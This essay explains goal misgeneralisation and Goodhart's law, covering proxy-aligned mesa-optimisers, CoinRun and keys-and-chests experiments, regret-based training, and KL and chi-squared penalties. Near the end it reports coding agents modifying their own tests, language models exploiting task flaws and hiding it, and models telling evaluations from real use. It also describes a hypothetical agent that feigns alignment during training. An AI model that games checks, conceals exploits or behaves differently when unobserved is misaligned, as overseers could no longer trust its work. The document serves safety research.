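Training can miss the difference between the proxy and the true goal even when the two don't coincide perfectly. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a training environment, or level, *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there and still fall short on the true goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A robot that follows smell loses at most 1 point in each distinguishing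 level and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible.

Training rarely finds the best policy. If it stops at a policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, that policy may be the smell-follower. With perfume in 1% of the training fields, the smell-follower comes within 0.01 of a perfect score. If 90% of the fields it later works in have perfume, and it loses more than 0.5 in each of them, its average loss will be more than 0.45.

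### Proxy alignment

Hubinger and colleagues wanted to know what happens when a trained system has an objective of its own. They call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score high on an objective it represents explicitly. A training procedure is an optimiser because it searches for good settings for a network. A bottle cap isn't, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for anything. If the network that training finds also searches, they call it a *mesa-optimiser* ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and call its objective the *mesa-objective*. Training settles on a mesa-objective that produced good scores, and programmers do not write it themselves.

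An agent is *proxy-aligned* if its own objective is a proxy for the training objective and pursuing that proxy works well during training. Hubinger and colleagues describe two simple cases with a robot that earns reward for clean floors.

In *side-effect alignment*, the robot's own objective is to sweep dusty floors, and this happens to produce what the designer rewards:

sweeping dusty floors (pursued) → clean floors (rewarded)

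If the robot finds that it can scatter the dust and sweep it up again, it will do so.

In *instrumental alignment*, the arrow runs the other way. The robot wants dust in its vacuum cleaner, and cleaning the floor is the easiest way to get it:

clean floors (rewarded) → dust in the vacuum cleaner (pursued)

This robot goes wrong when it discovers the soil in a potted plant.

More generally, a third thing may increase both what the robot pursues and what the tester rewards, as ripeness does with smell and food. Drawing the causal arrows helps the tester decide what to change. With side-effect alignment, what the robot pursues leads to what she rewards, so she should look for a way to break or undo that step. With instrumental alignment, she should look for an easier source of what the robot pursues.

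Proxies can also make learning easier, as the thirst penalty did in Hungry-Thirsty. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that agents may therefore become good at pursuing proxies first and pursue the training objective only later, if at all.

### The objection about internal search

*Malign generalization without internal search*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that an agent can remain capable in a new setting but pursue the wrong objective, even if it does no internal search. It might just switch between rules of thumb depending on the situation. A commenter added the example of ants, which sometimes walk in a circle until they die. The colony's behaviour amounts to a search spread over many ants, whether or not any single ant searches.

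*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, reports the first experiments on goal misgeneralisation. It also argues that the problem can occur without mesa-optimisation, and it does not claim to have produced a mesa-optimiser. This objection seems right for a designer who is testing behaviour, because a robot that goes to perfume instead of food brings home nothing to eat, whether it planned the trip or followed a simple rule. Internal search may still affect how bad the failure gets, because a system that searches can find new ways to pursue its objective in situations its training didn't cover.

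### Keys and chests

In 2019, Barnett proposed a small game to show an agent learning a proxy. The agent walks through a maze of keys and chests and picks up any key it reaches. Any key can open any chest, and opening a chest uses up both. The agent earns reward only for opening chests. In training there are many chests and few keys, so an agent that only collects keys will keep coming across chests to open. The tester then makes keys plentiful and chests scarce, much as calories became plentiful for people who still crave them.

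Each key opens one chest. With 3 keys and 10 chests, the agent can use every key, so collecting them all is correct, but with 10 keys and 3 chests, it can use only three, so the other seven are useless.

An agent might also open few chests because it is lost, so Barnett proposed testing it in a maze much larger than any in training. If it finds its way around and gathers many keys but leaves the chests closed, it can navigate but is using that skill for something other than opening chests. He also suggested writing two comparison agents by hand, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, and checking which one the trained agent resembles more.

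A commenter predicted that the result would depend on how much the agent could see. An agent that saw the whole maze could easily learn to go to the nearest key and then to the nearest chest, a strategy that also works when keys are plentiful. An agent that saw only the 5 × 5 squares around it would have to explore, and picking up every key in sight would work well in training. In the test it would keep picking up keys, though it would probably still open any chest it came across. Another commenter warned that collecting keys would not prove internal search, since a very simple policy could do it.

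Langosco and colleagues later built the game, with twice as many chests as keys in training and the reverse in testing. The trained agent routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although half the keys were useless and the delay lowered its discounted reward. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the keys in its inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen. The researchers did not compare wide and narrow views, so their result doesn't show whether the commenter's prediction is correct.

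### CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to test how agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left and must get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels with the coin at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

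The training levels varied widely in layout, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often, and placing it randomly in more levels reduced the misses further.

Counting coins makes the original agent look better than it was, because a character running right bumps into many coins by accident. *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, found that a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

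A tester would need roughly 1,400 levels for each agent before a gap of that size exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. She could learn more from fewer levels by putting the coin where a character running to the right would miss it.

Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent had learned to move right or to go to the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "go to the wall".

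The training method had two learned parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. From the critic alone, a designer would have concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

Two maze experiments show that the kind of variety in training affects whether an agent learns the objective or a cue. In the first, an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In the second, the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. Performance improved as they enlarged the region, but the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a few training levels with the coin placed anywhere were enough for a big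 improvement. The games differ in other ways, but an agent has less reason to stop heading for the corner if the cheese is always near it.

In the second maze, the reward during training was a yellow line. The test offered a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 runs. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designer cared about colour or shape, which training did not distinguish. The designer has to decide this before running the test. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of choice more systematically. It trains agents on one or two goal objects in succession, then counts which of two objects they pick in a new environment.

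### Wrong goals and lost skills

Shah and colleagues described an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a three-dimensional world. In training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, even though it could observe them. It could still navigate, so the problem was its goal. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it could no longer navigate and got stuck near the top of the map. The wrong goal did more damage than the lost skill, since following the bad bot earned a strongly negative score, while moving at random would usually have earned 0 or 1.

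Langosco and colleagues tried to make this distinction measurable. For each path through a 20 × 20 grid, they calculated whether it better fitted an agent heading for a particular square or a "device" that reacts in a fixed way to whatever is in front of it. The calculation gave a 0.9999 probability that paths towards the goal's former square were goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorised route. The researchers constructed these paths by hand, so the result tests the definition rather than a trained agent. The calculation also quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

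### Finding the revealing levels automatically

Adding exceptions to training works if the designer knows which exceptions to add. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed a way to find them without knowing the proxy. It uses *regret*, which, like Neth's ideal proxy loss, is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. An adversary picks the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. An agent that follows smell has much higher regret in fields with perfume, so it keeps training in those fields until it stops going to the perfume.

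An agent that can see which level it is in could, in principle, play every level perfectly, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. In the ideal case, training brings worst-case regret within ε of zero, which guarantees that the agent's regret is at most ε in any mixture of the levels, however rare the difficult ones were at first.

Their experiments used three grid games: a maze with cheese usually in one corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a new version of keys and chests, with 3 keys and 10 chests in ordinary levels and 10 keys and 3 chests in distinguishing ones. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the intended behaviour in the corner and key games, and about 1% in the dish game. Designers therefore cannot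 rely on the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun to work elsewhere.

In the corner game, every regret-based method the researchers tried worked at 1%. But the adversary has to estimate the best possible score in each level, and the practical version used the highest score the agent had ever reached there. In the keys and chests game, an agent rarely scores well by chance when there are 10 keys and only 3 chests, so this estimate was too low and the agent's regret looked small. The adversary therefore neglected the levels it should have chosen. The more flexible of the two methods, which also edits levels to make new ones, did worse than ordinary training in this game. When the researchers gave this method the exact best possible score, it worked in all three games at every share they tested above zero.

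If levels that distinguish the cue from the objective never occur in training, the adversary can't choose them unless its edits can create them. The method also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. It doesn't help a designer who rewards smell, because the agent earns the full reward by going to the perfume.

### Tests on language models

A few examples in a prompt can leave a goal ambiguous too. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of a model asking a user for two unknown values and then evaluating an expression. Gopher also did well with one or three unknowns. When there were no unknowns, it still tended to ask a question first, such as "What's 6?"

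Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and used reinforcement learning to train models from three families on 1,266 of them. The correct answer was always option A, so a model could earn the same reward by solving the problems or by always choosing A. A control group trained on the same questions with the answers shuffled. In both groups, the rewards accurately reflected whether the model's answer was correct. The researchers then tested the models on 135 new questions with the correct answer in random positions.

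Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67% right after the shuffled training. After the biased training it got about 26%, close to chance, and chose A 99% of the time. Llama 3.1-8B's share of A answers rose from 26% to 94%, and its accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly didn't pick up the bias, so a designer can't assume that one model will behave like another of about the same size.

The low accuracy could mean that the models had forgotten their mathematics, so the researchers also examined the reasoning each model wrote before its answer. In one case, the biased Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one juice box cost $2 more than another, which was option D, but then answered A. A strict check of the final number in the reasoning found this kind of mismatch in about 19% of that model's test answers. A language model acting as judge put the figure at 66%.

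The judge also flagged such mismatches in 31% of answers from one small model after unbiased training, so its figures are more useful for comparing conditions than as exact rates. Both measures rose sharply for Qwen2.5-3B, which is good evidence that the model could still solve many of the problems it got wrong.

Swapping the order of the options gave the clearest result. The researchers asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. After biased training, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when it was option A and in none when it was option B, so it was following the position and showed no preference for the harmful text. This result comes from one prompt, and most of the larger Qwen and Llama models almost never chose the harmful option in either position.

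The models in the study had at most about 14 billion parameters, and real training data will rarely have a confound this strong. But checking the training examples one at a time would not have revealed the problem, because each example was correct and the fault lay only in how they were arranged.

### A test procedure

The designer can begin by listing everything that accompanied reward in training. For the robot, this might include the food's smell, colour and place in the field, and the route of another robot that got there first. The list should also include steps towards the reward, like collecting keys. She can search her training records for features that predict reward nearly as well as food does, but she will also have to think of features nobody recorded.

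For each cue the agent might have learned, the tester builds a setting where following the cue and pursuing the objective require different actions. Suppose the figs were always in the north corner during training, and the robot can also recognise figs with its camera.

| Test field | If it seeks food | If it follows smell | If it heads for the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figs in the corner, as in training | Figs | Figs | Figs |
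| Figs in the middle, corner empty | Figs | Figs | Empty corner |
| Figs in the corner, perfume in the middle | Figs | Perfume | Figs |
| Scentless figs in the middle, perfume to the south, corner empty | Scentless figs | Perfume | Empty corner |

The last field separates all three possibilities at once but is also the least like training, and she may learn little from a robot that gets confused there. The middle two fields change one thing at a time. She should also swap positions, putting the perfume where the figs were, in case the robot just prefers one side of the field.

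Before interpreting a failure, she needs to know what the robot can do. For this reason, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) starts with ordinary capability tests before changing the environment and looking for information about the goal in the model's internal activity. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) scores an agent against what its abilities allow, where 1 means it used them fully and 0 means it did no better than chance.

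If random wandering yields 2 units of food and the robot's measured skills should yield 7, a robot that brings home 3 has covered one fifth of the gap and scores 0.2. A clumsy robot whose skills should yield only 3 would score 1 with the same 3 units. The first robot may be pursuing something other than food, while the second is limited by its skills.

She should also judge the robot by measures she didn't train it on. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) recommends testing on held-out proxies as well as held-out examples. If she trained the robot on the weight of the food, she could check how much sugar the food contains or how much of it people eat.

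If the robot goes to the food in all 60 test runs, its true failure rate in fields like those could still be as high as about 5%. She would need about 300 failure-free runs to bring that down to 1%. No number of runs can rule out a correlate she left off the list, because the robot may be following something that coincided with food in every test field.

A robot with the wrong objective may also pass the test because of a mistaken belief or a lack of skill. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that wants as little stuff as possible to exist and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

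In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, an agent earned reward for chopping trees, which grew back faster when more were standing. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster was always better, so its behavior couldn't show whether its goal was to chop fast or to chop sustainably. Once it became skilled, it cut down nearly all the trees and got almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some. Because a lack of skill can hide a problem like this, a designer should repeat her tests whenever the agent becomes more capable.

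Finally, a capable agent might recognise that it is being tested. Hubinger and colleagues describe a possible agent that behaves as its designers want during training because it is waiting until it can pursue a different objective. Barzdukas and colleagues cite extensive evidence that leading language models can tell artificial evaluations from real use. A model that can do this could behave well in tests and differently in real use, though the ability doesn't show that it has a hidden objective.

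## Deciding how hard to optimise the proxy

Sometimes a designer knows that her robot follows smell instead of food and accepts this because she has no better signal. She still has to decide how hard the robot should search for a strong smell. It could take the strongest-smelling of ten items or of ten thousand. The longer search may bring in more food or less, depending on why smell is an unreliable sign of food.

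### Searching through more items

Suppose smell equals food plus random noise, where food and noise are independent and each is normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (A food value of 0 means an average item, not an empty one.) If the robot could choose by food directly, the best of 100 items would have about 2.5 units of food on average. If it chooses by smell, the chosen item's smell averages about 3.55. Food and noise contribute equally to that average, so the item has about 1.8 units of food on average.

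This is the regressional kind of Goodhart's law. When smell and food are normally distributed, the robot gets a fixed share of the food it could get by choosing items by their food directly. That share equals the correlation between smell and food, which is 0.71 here. Searching more items always brings in more food.

Now suppose one item in a thousand also has perfume on it. The perfume adds at least 1,000 units of smell, and each doubling of its strength makes it an eighth as common. The table shows the average food in the chosen item.

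| Items compared | Chosen by food | Chosen by smell, normal noise | Chosen by smell, rare perfume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

When some items are perfumed, the robot does best if it compares between 100 and 200 items. Among 10,000 items, about ten are perfumed, and the robot takes the one with the strongest perfume. On average, that item has no more food than one picked at random, because the perfume varies so much in strength. If all the perfumed items had the same extra smell, the robot would in effect choose the best-smelling of those ten and average about 1.1 units of food.

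### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when errors in a proxy remove the whole gain from optimising it. The answer depends on whether the errors are *heavy-tailed*, which means that large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential decay. Formally, for an error X,

e^(tx) × P(X > x) → ∞ as x grows, for every t > 0

Normal noise is light-tailed and the perfume is heavy-tailed. With normal noise, a smell of 10 most likely comes from about 5 units of food and 5 of noise, because two fairly rare values together are much more likely than a single extremely rare one. With heavy-tailed noise, an enormous smell most likely comes from an enormous amount of noise and an ordinary amount of food.

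Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that accepts only items whose proxy score is above a threshold. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the accepted items falls back to the average for all items. This result requires that the true value and the error are independent, the true value has a finite average, the error is subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and very large true values become rare sufficiently faster than very large errors. If a few items held extraordinary amounts of food, and these were about as common as strong perfume, some of the strongest smells would lead to them and the result would not apply.

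By contrast, they also prove that raising the threshold raises the average true value without limit if the true value has no upper limit and the errors are independent of it and have tails as thin as those of normal noise.

Whether the error is independent of the goal matters as much as how heavy its tails are. In a counterexample from the paper, food follows a standard normal distribution. Smell is exactly right for items with food above 1 or below −1, and the items in between have normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The noise is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of food. But a smell of 10 is far more likely to come from a middling item with a large error than from an item with 10 units of food, so searching harder stops helping. Kwa and colleagues say that the average food in the selected items approaches 0 as the smell threshold rises. It should approach 1, because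 the middling items with the most food are the most likely to pass a high threshold, but the counterexample still works.

### A penalty that heavy tails defeat

Developers of language models face the same question when they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They learn a reward function from people's choices and train a model to maximise it, minus a penalty for departing from the original model:

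average reward − β × D, where D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the new model gives response x, Q(x) is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the two models behave identically. The penalty is meant to keep the new model's responses close to those for which the learned reward is accurate.

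If rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can earn an enormous average reward while D stays close to zero. Suppose the original model earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new model could earn more than 10,000 on one response in a thousand, instead of one in a trillion. This adds at least 10 to the average reward, but D is only about 0.02, the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 60% of the time. The other 999 responses are as good as before, so the average quality barely changes. If the original model's rewards followed a standard normal distribution, earning more than 10,000 on one response in a thousand would make D about 50,000.

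Kwa and colleagues use the term *catastrophic Goodhart* for this case, in which the proxy reward grows without limit while the true value is no better than the original model's. They prove that such policies exist, but training does not necessarily find them. They think reward and divergence are more likely to both grow, which could still allow real improvement. A designer can also rule out the problem by capping the reward, but if the true objective is itself heavy-tailed, the cap hides differences between extreme outcomes that matter. For example, capped rewards give a trading agent no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

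To find out whether real reward functions are heavy-tailed, researchers examined two open ones, built on models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random strings with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result on random strings. They then searched for inputs with unusually high scores. A model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would raise its average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of more than 13. They could search only a tiny part of the possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed too.

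### Goodhart curves

The KL penalty should work if the errors are light-tailed, but researchers had already seen optimisation against learned rewards go wrong. The best-known measurements are in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton. They trained reward functions to imitate a "gold standard" one, optimised language models against the imitations, and checked the results with the gold standard. The gold score first rose and then fell, as food does in the perfume column of the table. Researchers call this shape a Goodhart curve. The score fell less when the imitation was a larger model or had more training data.

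Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors in such reward functions are not independent of quality. A model that optimises for high error may produce text with features people dislike. They also mention other possibilities, such as heavier tails in the reward functions Gao and colleagues used.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) cite reports of coding agents that modified the tests used to score them. Neth cites 2025 research in which language models exploited flaws in coding tasks and hid that they had done so. The gains that Gao and colleagues saw from larger reward models may not carry over to these cases, because the agent can change the measurement itself.

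### How often the true reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for Goodhart curves in many small simulated environments, including grids, a cliff the agent had to avoid, branching trees and worlds with random transitions. They rescaled the true reward and the proxy so that the worst possible policy on each scored 0 and the best scored 1. They then optimised the proxy with increasing pressure, from completely random behaviour to the policy that maximises it. They increased the pressure by gradually reducing either a bonus for acting randomly or the randomness in how the agent chose among actions of different value.

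They measured the effect as a drop:

drop = highest true reward at any pressure − true reward at full pressure

If the true reward climbs to 0.8 and ends at 0.6, the drop is 0.2. If it never falls, the drop is zero. The true reward dropped in 19.3% of the 30,400 data points.

This percentage depends on how the researchers made the proxies. They drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and blended the two in different proportions to make ten proxies, ranging from nearly perfect to unrelated. A designer picks her proxy deliberately and might do better, or she might train in a much larger world and do worse. But the experiments show that a drop can happen without an adversary or a strange distribution of errors, and that it often doesn't happen even with a poor proxy.

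### Why the curve turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drop with the geometry from the thicket example, where policies are points and a reward function is a direction. Here, each point's coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points fill a flat-sided solid instead of a triangle.

Suppose that, on a flat map, the proxy improves towards the east and the true reward improves in a direction 50° north of east. Training starts in the middle of the map and moves east. After 10 units, the proxy has risen by 10 and the true reward by 10 × cos 50°, or about 6.4. Training then reaches the edge of what any policy can do, which runs 60° south of east.

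Training can still raise the proxy by moving along the edge. The edge is 60° from the proxy direction, so each unit of movement adds cos 60° = 0.5 to the proxy. But the edge is 60° + 50° = 110° from the true direction, so each unit also lowers the true reward by 0.34 (cos 110° ≈ −0.34). The proxy direction hasn't changed, and the true reward starts falling only because training can no longer move straight along it.

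This explains why drops are less common when the angle between the proxy and the true reward is small. Drops also become more likely as optimisation continues, because each new edge generally turns the path further from the proxy's direction.

### An early-stopping rule

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy, it could be as much as φ + θ away from the true direction. The true reward might therefore be falling once φ + θ exceeds 90°, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. She should stop when

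(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (size of the proxy reward)

The distance is between the points that represent the two policies, and the size is the length of the proxy's arrow. In the map example, the arrow has length 1 and θ is 50°, so the limit is sin 50° = 0.77. Moving east raises the proxy by 1 per unit of distance, which is above the limit, so training continues. Moving along the edge would raise it by only 0.5 per unit, so training stops on reaching the edge, with the true reward at 6.4.

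In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop, but the agents lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The loss can be this large because the rule guards against a drop in every reward within the angle θ of the proxy, not just the true one. On the map, if the edge ran 60° north of east, following it would still raise the proxy by 0.5 per unit, but the rule would still stop training. The edge would be only 10° from the true direction, so the robot would miss a true gain of 0.98 per unit.

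The designer also has to know θ. If she sets it too low, the rule may let the true reward fall as far as it would without any rule. If she sets it too high, training stops sooner than necessary. Karwowski and colleagues suggest that she could estimate the angle from expert judgements of the true reward, or from the method and amount of data used to learn a reward. She also needs to know how often the agent visits each state, and in a large environment such estimates can be noisy and resource-intensive.

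### Staying close to known behaviour

A designer who can't estimate that angle may still have an existing policy to compare with. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, call this the base policy. They count a reward function as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking happens when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy.

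In one of their examples, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic to reduce total commuting time. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because, under ordinary human driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. When the researchers optimised speed, this correlation broke down and commutes became longer than under the base policy. They saw the same pattern in simulations of pandemic policy and blood glucose control, and in language models trained on human feedback.

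The definition sets a modest standard. A robot that gathers slightly more food than it did by wandering around has not hacked its reward, even if a better signal would have doubled that amount. If the base policy is terrible, almost any policy meets the standard.

Their remedy is to subtract a penalty for departing from the base policy, but a different penalty from the usual one. It compares how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action, because a single different turn at a gate can take a robot somewhere entirely new even if it then moves just as before. It also uses the *chi-squared divergence* instead of the KL divergence:

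χ² = Σ (m(x) − m₀(x))² / m₀(x)

where m(x) is how often the new policy reaches x, and m₀(x) is how often the base policy does.

The large field from the first section shows the difference. It has 200 patches of each of the five ordinary kinds and one perfume spill. If the base policy chooses patches at random, it gets 5.4 units of food on average.

| New policy | Food | KL divergence | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
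| Random patch with a smell of 8 or more | 8.5 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Always the perfume | 0 | 6.9 | 1,000 |

The perfume policy has about eight times the KL divergence of the other policy but nearly 700 times the χ² divergence, so going to the perfume every time incurs a very large χ² penalty. In 2016, Taylor proposed limiting optimisation by choosing at random from the best-scoring options, under the name *quantilizer*.

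Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty of this kind gives a guaranteed minimum improvement in the true reward. The reason is that the proxy can be split into a part that follows the true reward and a leftover part that is uncorrelated with it. If the correlation is *r* and everything is measured in standard deviations under the base policy, a new policy can raise the average of the leftover part by at most √((1 − r²)χ²). If the proxy rises by *G*, the true reward must then rise by at least

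(G − √((1 − r²)χ²)) / r

In the field, *r* is 0.94. The policy that chooses among patches with a smell of 8 or more raises smell by 1.13 standard deviations, so the formula guarantees that food rises by at least about 0.77 standard deviations, or 2.2 units. The actual rise is 3.1 units. For the perfume policy, the formula gives a lower bound far below zero, so it doesn't guarantee any rise in food.

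In the experiments, penalties on states and actions worked better in every environment than penalties on actions alone, which were sometimes hard to tune. The χ² version was also less sensitive to penalty strength than the KL version and often achieved a higher true reward. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that switching from actions to states does not by itself fix the weakness of KL divergence under heavy-tailed errors.

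To use the guarantee, a designer has to know the correlation under the base policy, which means measuring the true objective on a sample of ordinary behaviour. This is usually much easier than measuring it everywhere. But the guarantee keeps the robot close to what it already does, so it is of little use to a designer who wants the robot to discover entirely new behaviour.

### What the proxy leaves out

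A subset proxy leaves out part of what the designer wants, as a count of harvested fruit leaves out the condition of the trees. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this kind of omission in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the state of the world has several attributes, and a person wants more of each. Each attribute has a lowest possible value, and because resources are limited, the attributes can't all be high at once. A robot optimises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes.

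Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. The squares add up to only 90, so the system can at first raise both without lowering the other two. Once the squares reach 100, it has to take resources from the other two. If no attribute can go below zero, it ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the rest, which lowers the total from 18 to about 14.1.

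Their first theorem generalises this outcome. If the optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its lowest possible value. If one of them were higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy and get a better score.

This outcome might still be acceptable, so they look for a condition that makes it harmful. They require the set of all states that the resources allow and that have at least a given level of utility to be *compact*. Roughly, this means that gains elsewhere cannot make up for an endless decline in any one attribute. They prove that this condition holds exactly when optimising any such proxy can push utility below any level, as long as one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough.

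Neth objects that the result depends too heavily on the condition "able to fall far enough". Let *x* be fruit harvested and *y* the condition of the trees. Suppose neither can be negative, resources require 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, true utility is x + y, and the robot maximises only *x*. It always ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. If it starts with 3 of each, utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, utility rises from 4 to 4.25, so the robot does some good even though it ruins the trees. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether utility rises or falls.

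He also argues that the condition excludes too much. It fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get, but a proxy can clearly do harm even with such a limit.

He proposes two replacements. *Minimal Balance* requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy then never reaches the best state, so the ideal proxy loss is positive. *Actual Balance* requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with this attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than today, so the actual proxy loss is positive. In the orchard, Minimal Balance holds for both starting points, because the best state has 3.32 of each. Actual Balance holds only when the start is 3 and 3.

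These conditions are easier to check than compactness, since a designer can ask whether she would accept dead trees in exchange for any harvest, however large. But assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, and most of the argument depends on the first theorem. A critic could reject that theorem's assumption that every attribute uses up resources the others need. If healthy trees bear more fruit, a robot that maximises the harvest has a reason to look after them. Both papers also describe only the end result of optimisation, and Neth acknowledges that they do not show how soon the harm begins.

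### Fixed objectives and very capable agents

Marklund and colleagues argue that the problem becomes catastrophic when an agent is capable enough. In their model, a designer has a true reward function over outcomes, with values between −1 and 1. She gives the agent a proxy reward function once, before it learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both reward functions are *consequentialist*, which here means that they depend only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.

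They define a catastrophe as a result below some safety threshold V†, which lies between the levels reached by two kinds of ignorant agent. The first knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. It is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and lies there, and the best it can achieve on average is V₀. The second knows the environment perfectly but maximises an arbitrary reward function, so it might rearrange the world into something nobody wants. They assume that even the best arbitrary reward function leads to a true reward close to zero, far below V₀.

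Their main theorem gives the minimum amount of information about the designer's wishes that the proxy must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ ε)

The number ε is slightly above the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary reward function. D(V† ‖ ε) is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V† and ε. It grows as good outcomes become harder to find by chance. The number *p* is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. An outcome's attainability is the chance that a capable agent aiming for it would succeed, averaged over the environments the agent might face.

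The factor 1/*p* arises because a good outcome identified by the proxy may turn out to be impossible. The agent therefore needs a list of good outcomes to fall back on, and the list has to contain about 1/*p* of them before it is likely to include one that the agent can reach.

In the paper's example, a coding agent runs the software for an energy grid, and an outcome is the whole future record of its requests, data and logs. The researchers suggest that specifying one good outcome might take terabytes, and that a list of good outcomes might need millions or billions of entries, which is more information than any designer could supply.

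They also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. The agent maximises λ times the proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, so λ measures optimisation pressure. However little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some λ let the agent do better than V₀. This requires only that some of those uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. The theorem shows that a suitable λ exists, but not how to find it or how large the benefit would be.

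### Which assumptions carry the conclusion

The size of the information bound depends on two numbers that nobody has measured. If V† = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is also one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, and a company could easily collect more data than that. The requirement becomes impractical only if good outcomes are extraordinarily rare or *p* is much smaller than one in a billion.

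A critic could also reject the assumption that rewards for different outcomes are independent, so that knowing one reveals nothing about the others. People and neural networks constantly generalise from one case to similar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version of the bound, in which outcomes within a group share the same reward and rewards are independent only between groups. This version depends on how attainable a whole group is.

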